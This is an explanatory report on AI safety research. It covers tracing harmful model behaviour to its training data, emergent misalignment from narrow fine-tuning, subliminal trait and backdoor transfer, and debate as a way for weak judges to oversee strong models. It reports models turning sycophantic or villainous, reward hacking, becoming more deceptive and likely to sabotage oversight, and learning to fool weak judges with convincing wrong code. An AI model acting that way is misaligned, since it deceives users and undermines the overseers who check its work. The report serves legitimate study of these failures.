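Suppose a flattering reply gets a high score in round 3 of training. The model flatters slightly more in round 4, more flattering replies get high scores, and by round 50 the habit is strong. Deleting the round 3 reply would change the data in every later round, so an investigator can't hold the rest of the data constant. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating influence only within a single round.

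That can give the wrong answer about the whole run. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that some training samples in a simple spacecraft-landing game looked harmful in the short term but helped in the long run. Its method follows influence across rounds. On two simulated robots, the method had datamodeling scores of about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Ignoring the effect on later data made almost no difference to the scores, which is encouraging because that effect is the hardest to calculate. However, the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so a habit had little time to reinforce itself.

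*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) is the most careful test of attribution for language models. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". After a brief warm-up on ten examples, reinforcement learning gave a bonus to some of the early rollouts (replies the model produces during training) that contained QZXBT. Attribution methods then had to find the rollouts that had received the bonus.

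In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining the model without these replies lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other replies had no effect.

Several gradient-based attribution methods found the rewarded replies at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, without regard to the behaviour. In two of the three runs, this control matched or beat every attribution method.

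The reason is that the training algorithm compares the replies in a small group with each other. If four replies all score 0, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. If one gets a bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the differences are +6, −2, −2 and −2. The algorithm divides these by their standard deviation, about 3.5, and makes the reply with the bonus more likely and the others less likely. Bonuses therefore created large gradients in steps that would otherwise have had small ones. The attribution methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but they couldn't pick out the replies responsible within those steps, because the researcher had recorded only one gradient per step.

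Nautiyal then calculated gradients for individual replies. The original text was gone, so the model generated new replies. By this point the model produced QZXBT so readily that a reply's fluency (the probability the model assigned to its words) predicted the planted behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows how well the methods predicted the behaviour after correcting for fluency. Each figure is the probability that a method scores a reply with the behaviour above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

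| Training run | Gradient similar to the planted behaviour's | Size of gradient only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The three runs differed only in their random seeds, yet they support different conclusions. A researcher who had done only the second run could have reported a success. Even that model's result fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when measured on a new set of its replies.

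In all three runs, the gradient at the planted word itself, as opposed to the whole reply, pointed in the expected direction. Attribution to single words or phrases may therefore work better, although a behaviour such as flattery isn't confined to one word. The experiment used one small model and one artificial habit, so it can't show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally. But it gives good reason to distrust any success from a single run without these controls.

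### Text search and classifiers as competitors

BM25, a decades-old search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model and very little compute. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25 was better than gradient methods at finding training texts that state a given fact. In their own experiment, it found the removed sentences for reflexives perfectly, because those sentences contain distinctive words like "himself".

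Defenders of attribution can reply that a model may not have learned a fact from the text that states it. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported well. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the 660. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also guess a fact from related facts, which a search for the fact itself would not find.

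*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods find the supporting texts when shared words are no longer a reliable clue, by replacing names in those texts, for instance Microsoft with Google. On Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 put 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, and the best gradient method put 63%. Searching for texts with similar activations also found 63%, with less computation. On a smaller model, the gradient methods did better than both BM25 and the activation search.

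The same benchmark includes a task more directly related to safety, finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best attribution method scored 0.70. When the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, WildGuard's score barely changed, but the best attribution method fell to about 0.52 because it kept flagging the refusals.

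This is slightly unfair to attribution, because a refusal may well influence how a model answers a toxic request without being harmful itself. But a developer who wants to remove toxic text needs to know which examples are harmful, and a classifier that reads the data can identify them. Attribution wasn't the best tool for this task, although retraining without the 30 examples that one method ranked highest did make models safer.

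### Behaviours without a culprit

A more basic objection is that many behaviours may not come from a small set of examples. Anthropic reported in 2023 that a small fraction of the training data typically accounts for most of the influence on a reply, but that this fraction still contains very many passages, each with a tiny effect.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Yet the researchers found no example in the data of a model giving in like this. The user made a factual correction in only 11 pairs, and those were reasonable requests.

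The sycophancy came from a difference between the models that wrote the replies. In half the dataset, a large model wrote all the preferred replies and a small one wrote all the rejected ones, and the large model was about 22 times as sycophantic. Each pair looked harmless, but together they trained the student to be more like the large model and less like the small one. When the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs, sycophancy fell to 0.6%.

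If the 20-point rise in sycophancy were spread evenly over all the pairs, each pair would account for less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and removing 60,000 of them would undo less than a quarter of the rise. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs, and sycophancy barely changed. They chose the pairs with a probe-based attribution method that works well on some other behaviours.

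Other models may become sycophantic at other stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three model families using different measures of sycophancy and found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had largely established it, and that preference training often added little. In either case, an investigator probably won't be able to trace the sycophancy to a few bad examples.

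### Where attribution can still help

Attribution is most useful when a fairly small group of examples causes a behaviour without resembling it. An attacker might plant such examples, or they might get in by accident, as in some cases of emergent misalignment. A classifier or text search will usually be better at finding examples that look harmful, and deleting a shortlist of examples won't remove a behaviour that comes from the whole dataset.

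In such cases attribution can help with diagnosis, but only by producing a shortlist. To confirm the shortlist, developers can retrain without the listed examples and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random, as Nautiyal did. They should also try removing the same number chosen by text search, because if that works as well, computing the gradients was unnecessary. These tests are practical for fine-tuning, where a run may take hours. For pretraining they would be far too expensive at full scale, and a test on a smaller model may mislead, because influence changed so much with model size in the 2023 results.

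Attribution to whole data sources is also more promising than attribution to single examples. Blank and colleagues found the source of their problem by training on each half of the preference data separately, which took two extra runs and no influence functions. A developer who learns that one pair of teacher models causes sycophancy can replace them, even if no single reply caused it. When there are many sources, attribution estimates could help developers decide which ones to test by retraining.

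Attribution can't show that a dataset is safe. The methods disagree too much for one method's shortlist to be strong evidence of safety, even if every example on it looks harmless. And a developer who inspected the OLMo preference data one pair at a time would have found nothing wrong with it.

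## When narrow training data changes a model's behaviour broadly

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Training-data attribution should be most useful in cases like this.

### Six thousand coding tasks

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. About one in five answers was cartoonishly villainous, according to the Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports an exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model replied that AIs should enslave humans.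 *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code when the training prompts explained that the code was for educational purposes, so insecure code was not enough by itself to cause misalignment. The misaligned models apparently learned from the mismatch between an innocent request and a harmful reply.

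Owain Evans, one of the researchers, stressed in comments quoted by Futurism that the result also differs from a jailbreak. A jailbroken model does harmful things when asked, whereas this model refused to give a recipe for napalm but recommended robbing people when someone asked how to make money quickly.

A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have found bad code and could reasonably have treated it as a quality problem. To decide whether a dataset is safe, developers have to know what the examples contain and also predict what a model will generalise from them.

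*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect also occurs outside code. The OpenAI researchers generated wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on any one of these datasets made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers worry about careless data collection, attackers who poison fine-tuning data with innocent-looking mistakes, and models that learn to cheat on tasks nobody can grade properly.

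### A feature for villains

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used an SAE trained on pretraining text, with 2.1 million features, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of these and picked the ten that controlled misalignment best.

One of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

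In the researchers' explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. If the fine-tuning data consists of bad advice, the model can easily learn to predict it by strengthening a character who gives bad advice. This also strengthens the character's other behaviours, such as giving opinions about humanity and tips on robbing people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim about pretraining. In OLMo 3, directions for character traits were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model.

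OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports that fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens a feature that is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. This feature weakened more than any other. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and the answers stayed coherent.

### An early warning, with qualifications

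The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before any behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples. The model became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

This is an advantage over the behavioural test, but it's hard to say how large. The researchers chose the feature because it distinguished models they already knew to be misaligned. And a model that scores zero with 5% bad data may never do anything wrong, in which case the feature reflects how the model was trained and doesn't predict its behaviour. There is stronger evidence from a model trained to cheat on real programming problems, where the feature also rose. That model scored zero on the main test as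 well, but in other tests it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The method may also work when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. The researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, not the test prompts, and found the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcastic characters among the top 100. An auditor would have to read 100 labels and guess which ones mattered, which is feasible.

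The feature was hardly needed to correct the model. Another 35 small steps of fine-tuning on secure code, using fewer than 150 examples, cut the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Someone could also have come up with the persona explanation without an SAE by reading o3-mini's chain of thought. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, the model sometimes wrote there that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning like this, and the SAE did add something for that model.

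### Scoring data with a persona vector

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which don't require an SAE. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can use the resulting direction to predict how narrow fine-tuning will shift the model's personality, and can control the shift by steering along it.

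Chen and colleagues also used these directions to screen data before training. For each example, they compare the reply in the dataset with the reply the model would have written anyway:

projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the training reply, y′ is the model's own reply, and a is the activation averaged over a reply. Suppose v is (1, 0, 1) in a toy model with three activations.

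| Training example | Activation for training reply | Activation for model's own reply | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless investment advice | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| A villain's speech in a story | (4, 0, 3) | (3, 1, 3) | 7 − 6 = 1 |

The speech lies further along the evil direction than the investment advice does. But the model would have written a similar speech even before training on it, so that training should change the model little.

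### Aiming influence at a direction

An ordinary influence function, explained in the previous section, estimates which training examples made a particular reply more likely. This works poorly for a trait like malice because any malicious reply also has a topic, and the function can pick out examples related to that topic instead of the malice. For a reply about revenge that mentioned identity checks and privacy law, influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

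Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the reply with a direction in activation space. In the formula from the previous section, the measurement f becomes v · a(x), the distance that the activation on a test prompt x extends along v:

influence on the concept = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For the same reply about revenge, this picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

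The formula is as slow to compute as the original. However, Kowal and colleagues show that it contains the persona-vector method as a rough approximation. First replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature. By the chain rule, each gradient is then a gradient with respect to activations, multiplied by a table of how the activations depend on the weights. Ignoring these tables too leaves

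−v · ∇ₐL(z)

which measures how far training on z would push the activations along v. Training pushes them from the model's own reply towards the reply in the dataset, so the result is roughly the projection difference. If one also leaves out the model's own reply, only v · a(x, y) remains. Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter. It would rank the villain's speech above the investment advice.

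The researchers tested all of these methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: nasty opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the rating substantially in every case, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked examples could make a model's answers more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was about 10 with only those examples and about 1 with the full dataset, according to a summary of the paper by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work.

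| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The vector filter is over 20 times as fast as the gradient methods, and the table doesn't include the time those methods need to prepare the Hessian. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as the nasty opinions did. But they did much worse when the training data was about something else, which is when a developer would most need a warning. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so there is little reason for its activation to lie along an evil direction before training.

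Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. That is a good result for the method that needs the least compute, though the evil ratings all fall within two points of each other on a 100-point scale.

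### A language model that reads the data

The obvious alternative is to have a language model read every example and reject the bad ones. Rosser and Lee compared the methods in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 items that each method ranked highest, and retrained the model.

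| Method used to choose the 6,000 | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

The language model clearly performed best but was the most expensive method, and the probe got most of the benefit at a much lower cost. Influence functions barely improved on chance. Coalson, Bae and colleagues likewise found in *IF-Guide* that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, and had to score individual tokens instead.

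Reckless financial advice is easy to recognise, so the test favours methods that judge training examples by their text. Still, it shows that when bad examples are this recognisable, methods based on activations or gradients add little beyond costing less to run.

### Bad advice of unequal weight

Even when every training example is bad, some may do more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the data, using different methods to select which fifth, and retrained 12 times for each selection method.

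| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential, by influence functions | About 40% |
| Least influential, by influence functions | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

In the previous section, the safety classifier WildGuard was better than attribution at finding unsafe examples. Here, influence functions captured something that WildGuard mostly missed. They also did better than a language model that scored each example for traits such as wrongness, overconfidence and subtlety. Training on a well-chosen 5% of the data produced up to 60% misaligned answers, compared with about 20% for a different 5%.

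These gains are of little use to a developer. A model that gives harmful answers 40% of the time is hardly safer than one that does so 45% of the time, and the obvious remedy is to remove all the bad advice from the training data. When Paulo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and filtering with it reduced misalignment about as well as filtering with influence functions.

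The experiment is more valuable as evidence that attribution measures something real, although Paulo and colleagues couldn't work out why some examples matter more. Part of the reason may be that some examples are less effective at training the model to give bad advice on the original subject. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave such advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. The scores also depend on the model. The rankings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of one model, but the correlation between different models was much lower, and for career advice it was sometimes negative. A list of the worst examples computed with one model would therefore be a poor guide to which examples to remove when training another.

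### A fault nobody planted

In these experiments the researchers knew that the data was bad. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in April 2026, describes an accidental fault that arose when the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Before this training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request also set a format, such as "no more than 50 words".

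To trace the fault, Goodfire took 150 requests that only the later model complied with when such an instruction was attached. For each request, it subtracted the activation for the earlier model's refusal from the activation for the later model's answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. It also subtracted the activation for the rejected reply from that for the preferred reply in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with this direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the request was for explicit or insulting material, often with detailed instructions about style, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused.

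Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping their labels cut harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in maths ability. Both reductions were larger than those from a gradient method and from a language model that rated the toxicity of the replies, though these two methods did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed.

Goodfire says that once the probe is built, using it costs about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the language model. But building it meant sampling around 3.2 million replies, since Goodfire ran 8,000 candidate requests 100 times each through two models, both with and without the extra instruction. Goodfire also gave the language model an easier task than it could have, asking it to rate only toxicity and not showing it the 150 examples of the fault. A version that also rated how well replies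 followed instructions did no better, so this may not have mattered much.

Even so, this is the most convincing success of attribution in the report's cases, because the fault arose naturally and retraining confirmed the cause. The largest reduction again came from working with whole sources. Twenty language models had written the training replies, and removing every pair that involved the four worst models cut harmful replies by 84%. But four ranking methods each produced a different list of the four worst, and the 84% comes from the list that worked best.

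Most ordinary behaviours have been harder to remove. After their success with financial advice, Rosser and Lee tried the same methods on seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after fine-tuning, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of documents ranked highest for each behaviour. With a few exceptions, this worked no better than removing documents at random, whichever method they used. Only about 0.2% of the documents include a statement that someone's feelings are valid, yet removing 10% of the data had no effect on how often the model said this. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold text. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour they could clearly filter out.

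When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems, most of the habits appeared anyway. They suspect the model had already learned an assistant character with all these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings it out. This would fit the persona explanation, but with a harmless persona. Their experiment used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1% of the usual data, so a full run might teach more of these habits directly.

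### Traits hidden in number sequences

All of these filtering methods depend on some examples being suspicious enough for a reader, a probe or a gradient-based method to flag. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the experiment, a teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply containing anything other than numbers and separators. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to choose cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced this with several animals. In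 one version, number sequences from a teacher told that it loved wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Students can pick up harmful traits in the same way as a love of wolves. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes students that picked up violent tendencies from training data with no references to violence. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students can also acquire skills, and that they can acquire part of a backdoor without seeing its trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

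### Why imitation can't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that we should expect some transfer of this kind. In their setup, the teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher learns its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. If J is the matrix of how much each of the model's outputs changes with each weight on some unrelated input, then the teacher's outputs on that input shift by approximately JΔ.

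The student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate α, gradient descent moves its weights by

s = α Jᵀ J Δ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ · s = α Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ = α ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher learned its trait by gradient descent on some loss, its step Δ points down the slope of that loss. The student's step therefore can't increase that loss, whatever the input is about, except through corrections that become negligible when the steps are small enough.

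Suppose a teacher and a student each start with two weights at zero, and the teacher's weights then change to (3, 1). Let a model's preference for owls be 3 times the first weight, plus the second, so the teacher's is now 10. Let its output on number sequences be the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's is now 2. If the student is trained to imitate this output with a learning rate of ½, its weights become (1, −1). Its second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but its preference for owls has still risen from 0 to 2, even though it was trained only on number sequences.

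The proof doesn't show that the effect will be large. If the teacher's change makes no difference to its outputs on the chosen inputs, JΔ is zero and nothing passes to the student. The proof also depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the student started from a different point, the product would contain two different tables in place of JᵀJ, and it could be positive or negative. This fits the experiments, in which traits mainly passed between copies of the same model.

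Real training is also messier because it takes many steps and the student sees sampled and filtered numbers instead of the teacher's exact outputs. In addition, prompting a teacher with an instruction doesn't change its weights, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector.

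### Tracing what the text doesn't show

No language model, however capable, can find the signal by reading the number sequences, because the signal consists of small differences between the numbers the teacher chose and those the student would have chosen. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that traced it to "divergent tokens", where teacher and student predict different digits. Leaving these tokens out of training removed the effect. Which tokens diverge depends on the models, so nobody can identify them from the text alone, but access to the models could help.

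Researchers made some progress on tracing such traits in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares the change in the student's weights with directions for different words, calculated from the original model. This can identify the acquired trait without the training data. The paper also cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Both methods identify what the student learned, or would learn, but not which examples were responsible. There may be no particular examples to identify, since the trait is probably spread thinly over thousands of sequences.

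Reinforcement learning can make the signal even harder to detect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own texts and a judge with a hidden preference only scored them, but the student still picked up the preference from how the judge ranked its attempts. Someone checking for this would have to examine the scores as well as the texts. Judges with the same preference had no detectable effect if they were built on another model or from other data.

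It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when they removed the line "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and the sentence after it. This sensitivity makes accidental transfer less likely to matter, but it also means that a safety test with a slightly different prompt could miss a trait that users would see. According to the Nature Asia summary of the original study, the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

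OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from the models that wrote its preference data, which suggests that something similar can happen by accident. The easiest precaution against both is to record which model generated each part of a dataset, and to audit that model before training another on its output.

### What could be known before training

Several of these methods can only explain a change after it has happened, because they need the fine-tuned model.

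| Method | Earliest use | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the data | Before training | A description of the behaviour |
| Vector filter and projection difference | Before training | A direction for the trait |
| Toxic persona feature | After some fine-tuning, possibly before behaviour changes | A feature already linked to misalignment |
| Influence functions and Concept Influence | After fine-tuning | Examples of the behaviour, or a direction and test prompts |
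| Goodfire's probe | After fine-tuning | Prompts on which the old and new models differ |
| Reading a trait from the change in weights | After fine-tuning | Candidate words |

The methods in the first two rows can predict which training examples will cause harmful behaviour, and retraining has confirmed many of their predictions. But they only predict behaviours that someone has thought to test for. In early 2025, a developer with a dataset of insecure code would have had no reason to check whether training on it would make a model express a wish to enslave humanity. No method here has yet correctly predicted, from an unfamiliar dataset, a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had in mind.

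The persona explanation comes closest, because developers can ask what sort of character would write the replies in any dataset. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is not. Models trained on the first kind of example became broadly misaligned, and models trained on the second did not. A language model could assess the implied character of every example before training starts. To catch a change that can't be predicted from the text, a developer could fine-tune on a small sample first, then run behavioural tests and check the persona features. The results with 5% bad data suggest that the features would sometimes reveal a problem that the tests missed.

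## Supervising strong models with weaker judges

Developers can screen a dataset before they train on it, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples and a judge decides which ones to reinforce. Training then favours whatever looks right to the judge, so researchers working on scalable oversight try to make judges that are weaker than the model harder to fool.

Suppose a model can't solve some of the programming problems it is given. On those, it can admit failure, which the judge approves 10% of the time, or submit code that looks right but is wrong, which the judge approves 60% of the time because checking it properly would take a day. Training that rewards approval will then push the model towards submitting convincing but wrong code. A slightly better judge doesn't change this, because admitting failure earns more reward only if the judge approves wrong code less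 than 10% of the time.

The damage may spread beyond code. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models which learn to exploit inaccurate rewards in simple ways, such as flattery, can go on to tamper with the reward itself. OpenAI also made o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding wrong answers (see the previous section), and a judge who can't tell wrong answers from right ones could do the same by accident. Interpretability could at best find such a fault after the model had learned it, and someone would still have to correct it. A more accurate judge might prevent it, but would do nothing about faults that come from pretraining or from data that looks harmless one example at a time, like the preference pairs that made OLMo 3 sycophantic.

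### From critics to debates

The simplest way to help a judge is to add a critic, a second model that reads the answer and points out flaws. If the answer is a program and the critic reports that line 412 fails on an empty list, the judge can check that line in a minute. This approach assumes that finding flaws is easier than producing correct answers. But the critic may be wrong, and the judge may not be able to tell. A third model could then point out flaws in the criticism.

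Irving, Christiano and Amodei took this idea further in 2018 and proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In a strict version, the judge never has to follow the whole argument. Suppose one debater defends a wrong answer with a calculation of 1,024 steps. The other debater asks for the result after step 512. If that result is wrong, the error is in the first half. Otherwise, it's in the second. After ten halvings, the judge has only one step to check.

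This works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error. A dishonest debater might build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), theorists have worked out conditions under which some forms of debate remain reliable despite such arguments. Most experiments use a looser version of debate, in which the judge reads the full exchange and picks a winner.

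### Teena's hike

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text.

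One question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the first, they look for uranium, find nothing and have lunch. In the second, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way.

The debater arguing for the wrong answer quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who heard only this debater would probably have believed it. But the other debater pointed out that Eddie gives the explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. The first debater replied only that the timing didn't matter because Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

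The tool could confirm that the isotope passage was in the story, but not that it happened on the hike. The judge learned this only because a second model had an incentive to bring it up. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
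| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge and brought human judges close to the level of people who had read the story. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing a poor quotation.

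Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated highest. This is a crude imitation of training for a judge's approval. Greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, where it helped the side arguing for the truth more than its opponent. The effect in debate is what one would want from a training method. Having another model criticise each argument before a rewrite worked less well than picking the best of several. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing useful criticism is harder than recognising good arguments, but these critics were helping the debaters, so the result is only weak evidence of how much a critic would help a judge.

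### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Khan and colleagues' judges were weaker only because they hadn't read the story. A judge of a very capable model may have all the documents the model has and still be unable to follow its reasoning. The quotation tool was also important, since without it a debater could have invented a plot.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tried debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. In most of them, the judge was a weaker model than the debaters but had the same information. Debate beat consultancy on every task. However, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time, so the comparison with a judge who answers alone is more important. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, the judge did better with debate than alone, but not as well as when given the text. On the other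 tasks, debate had a small advantage over the judge alone or none.

This result is much weaker than the 28-point gain, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the debaters passing on information, and that debate did less to make up for a lack of skill. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because the judges probably had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. They also tested only the judges' accuracy, and did not train a model on the verdicts to see whether it became more honest, which is the purpose of the method.

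They also found that when a lone consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to be convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. Training on these verdicts would not push the model toward right answers, however often the judges happened to be correct, because right and wrong answers would receive the same average reward. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and right choices only slightly more often, so right answers would receive a higher average reward.

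### People and persuasive models

Most people who use AI are in the position of a judge in consultancy, because they hear from one model and have to decide whether to accept its answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Experiments from November 2026 suggest that they aren't very good at this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims, and people who were unsure at first were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth.

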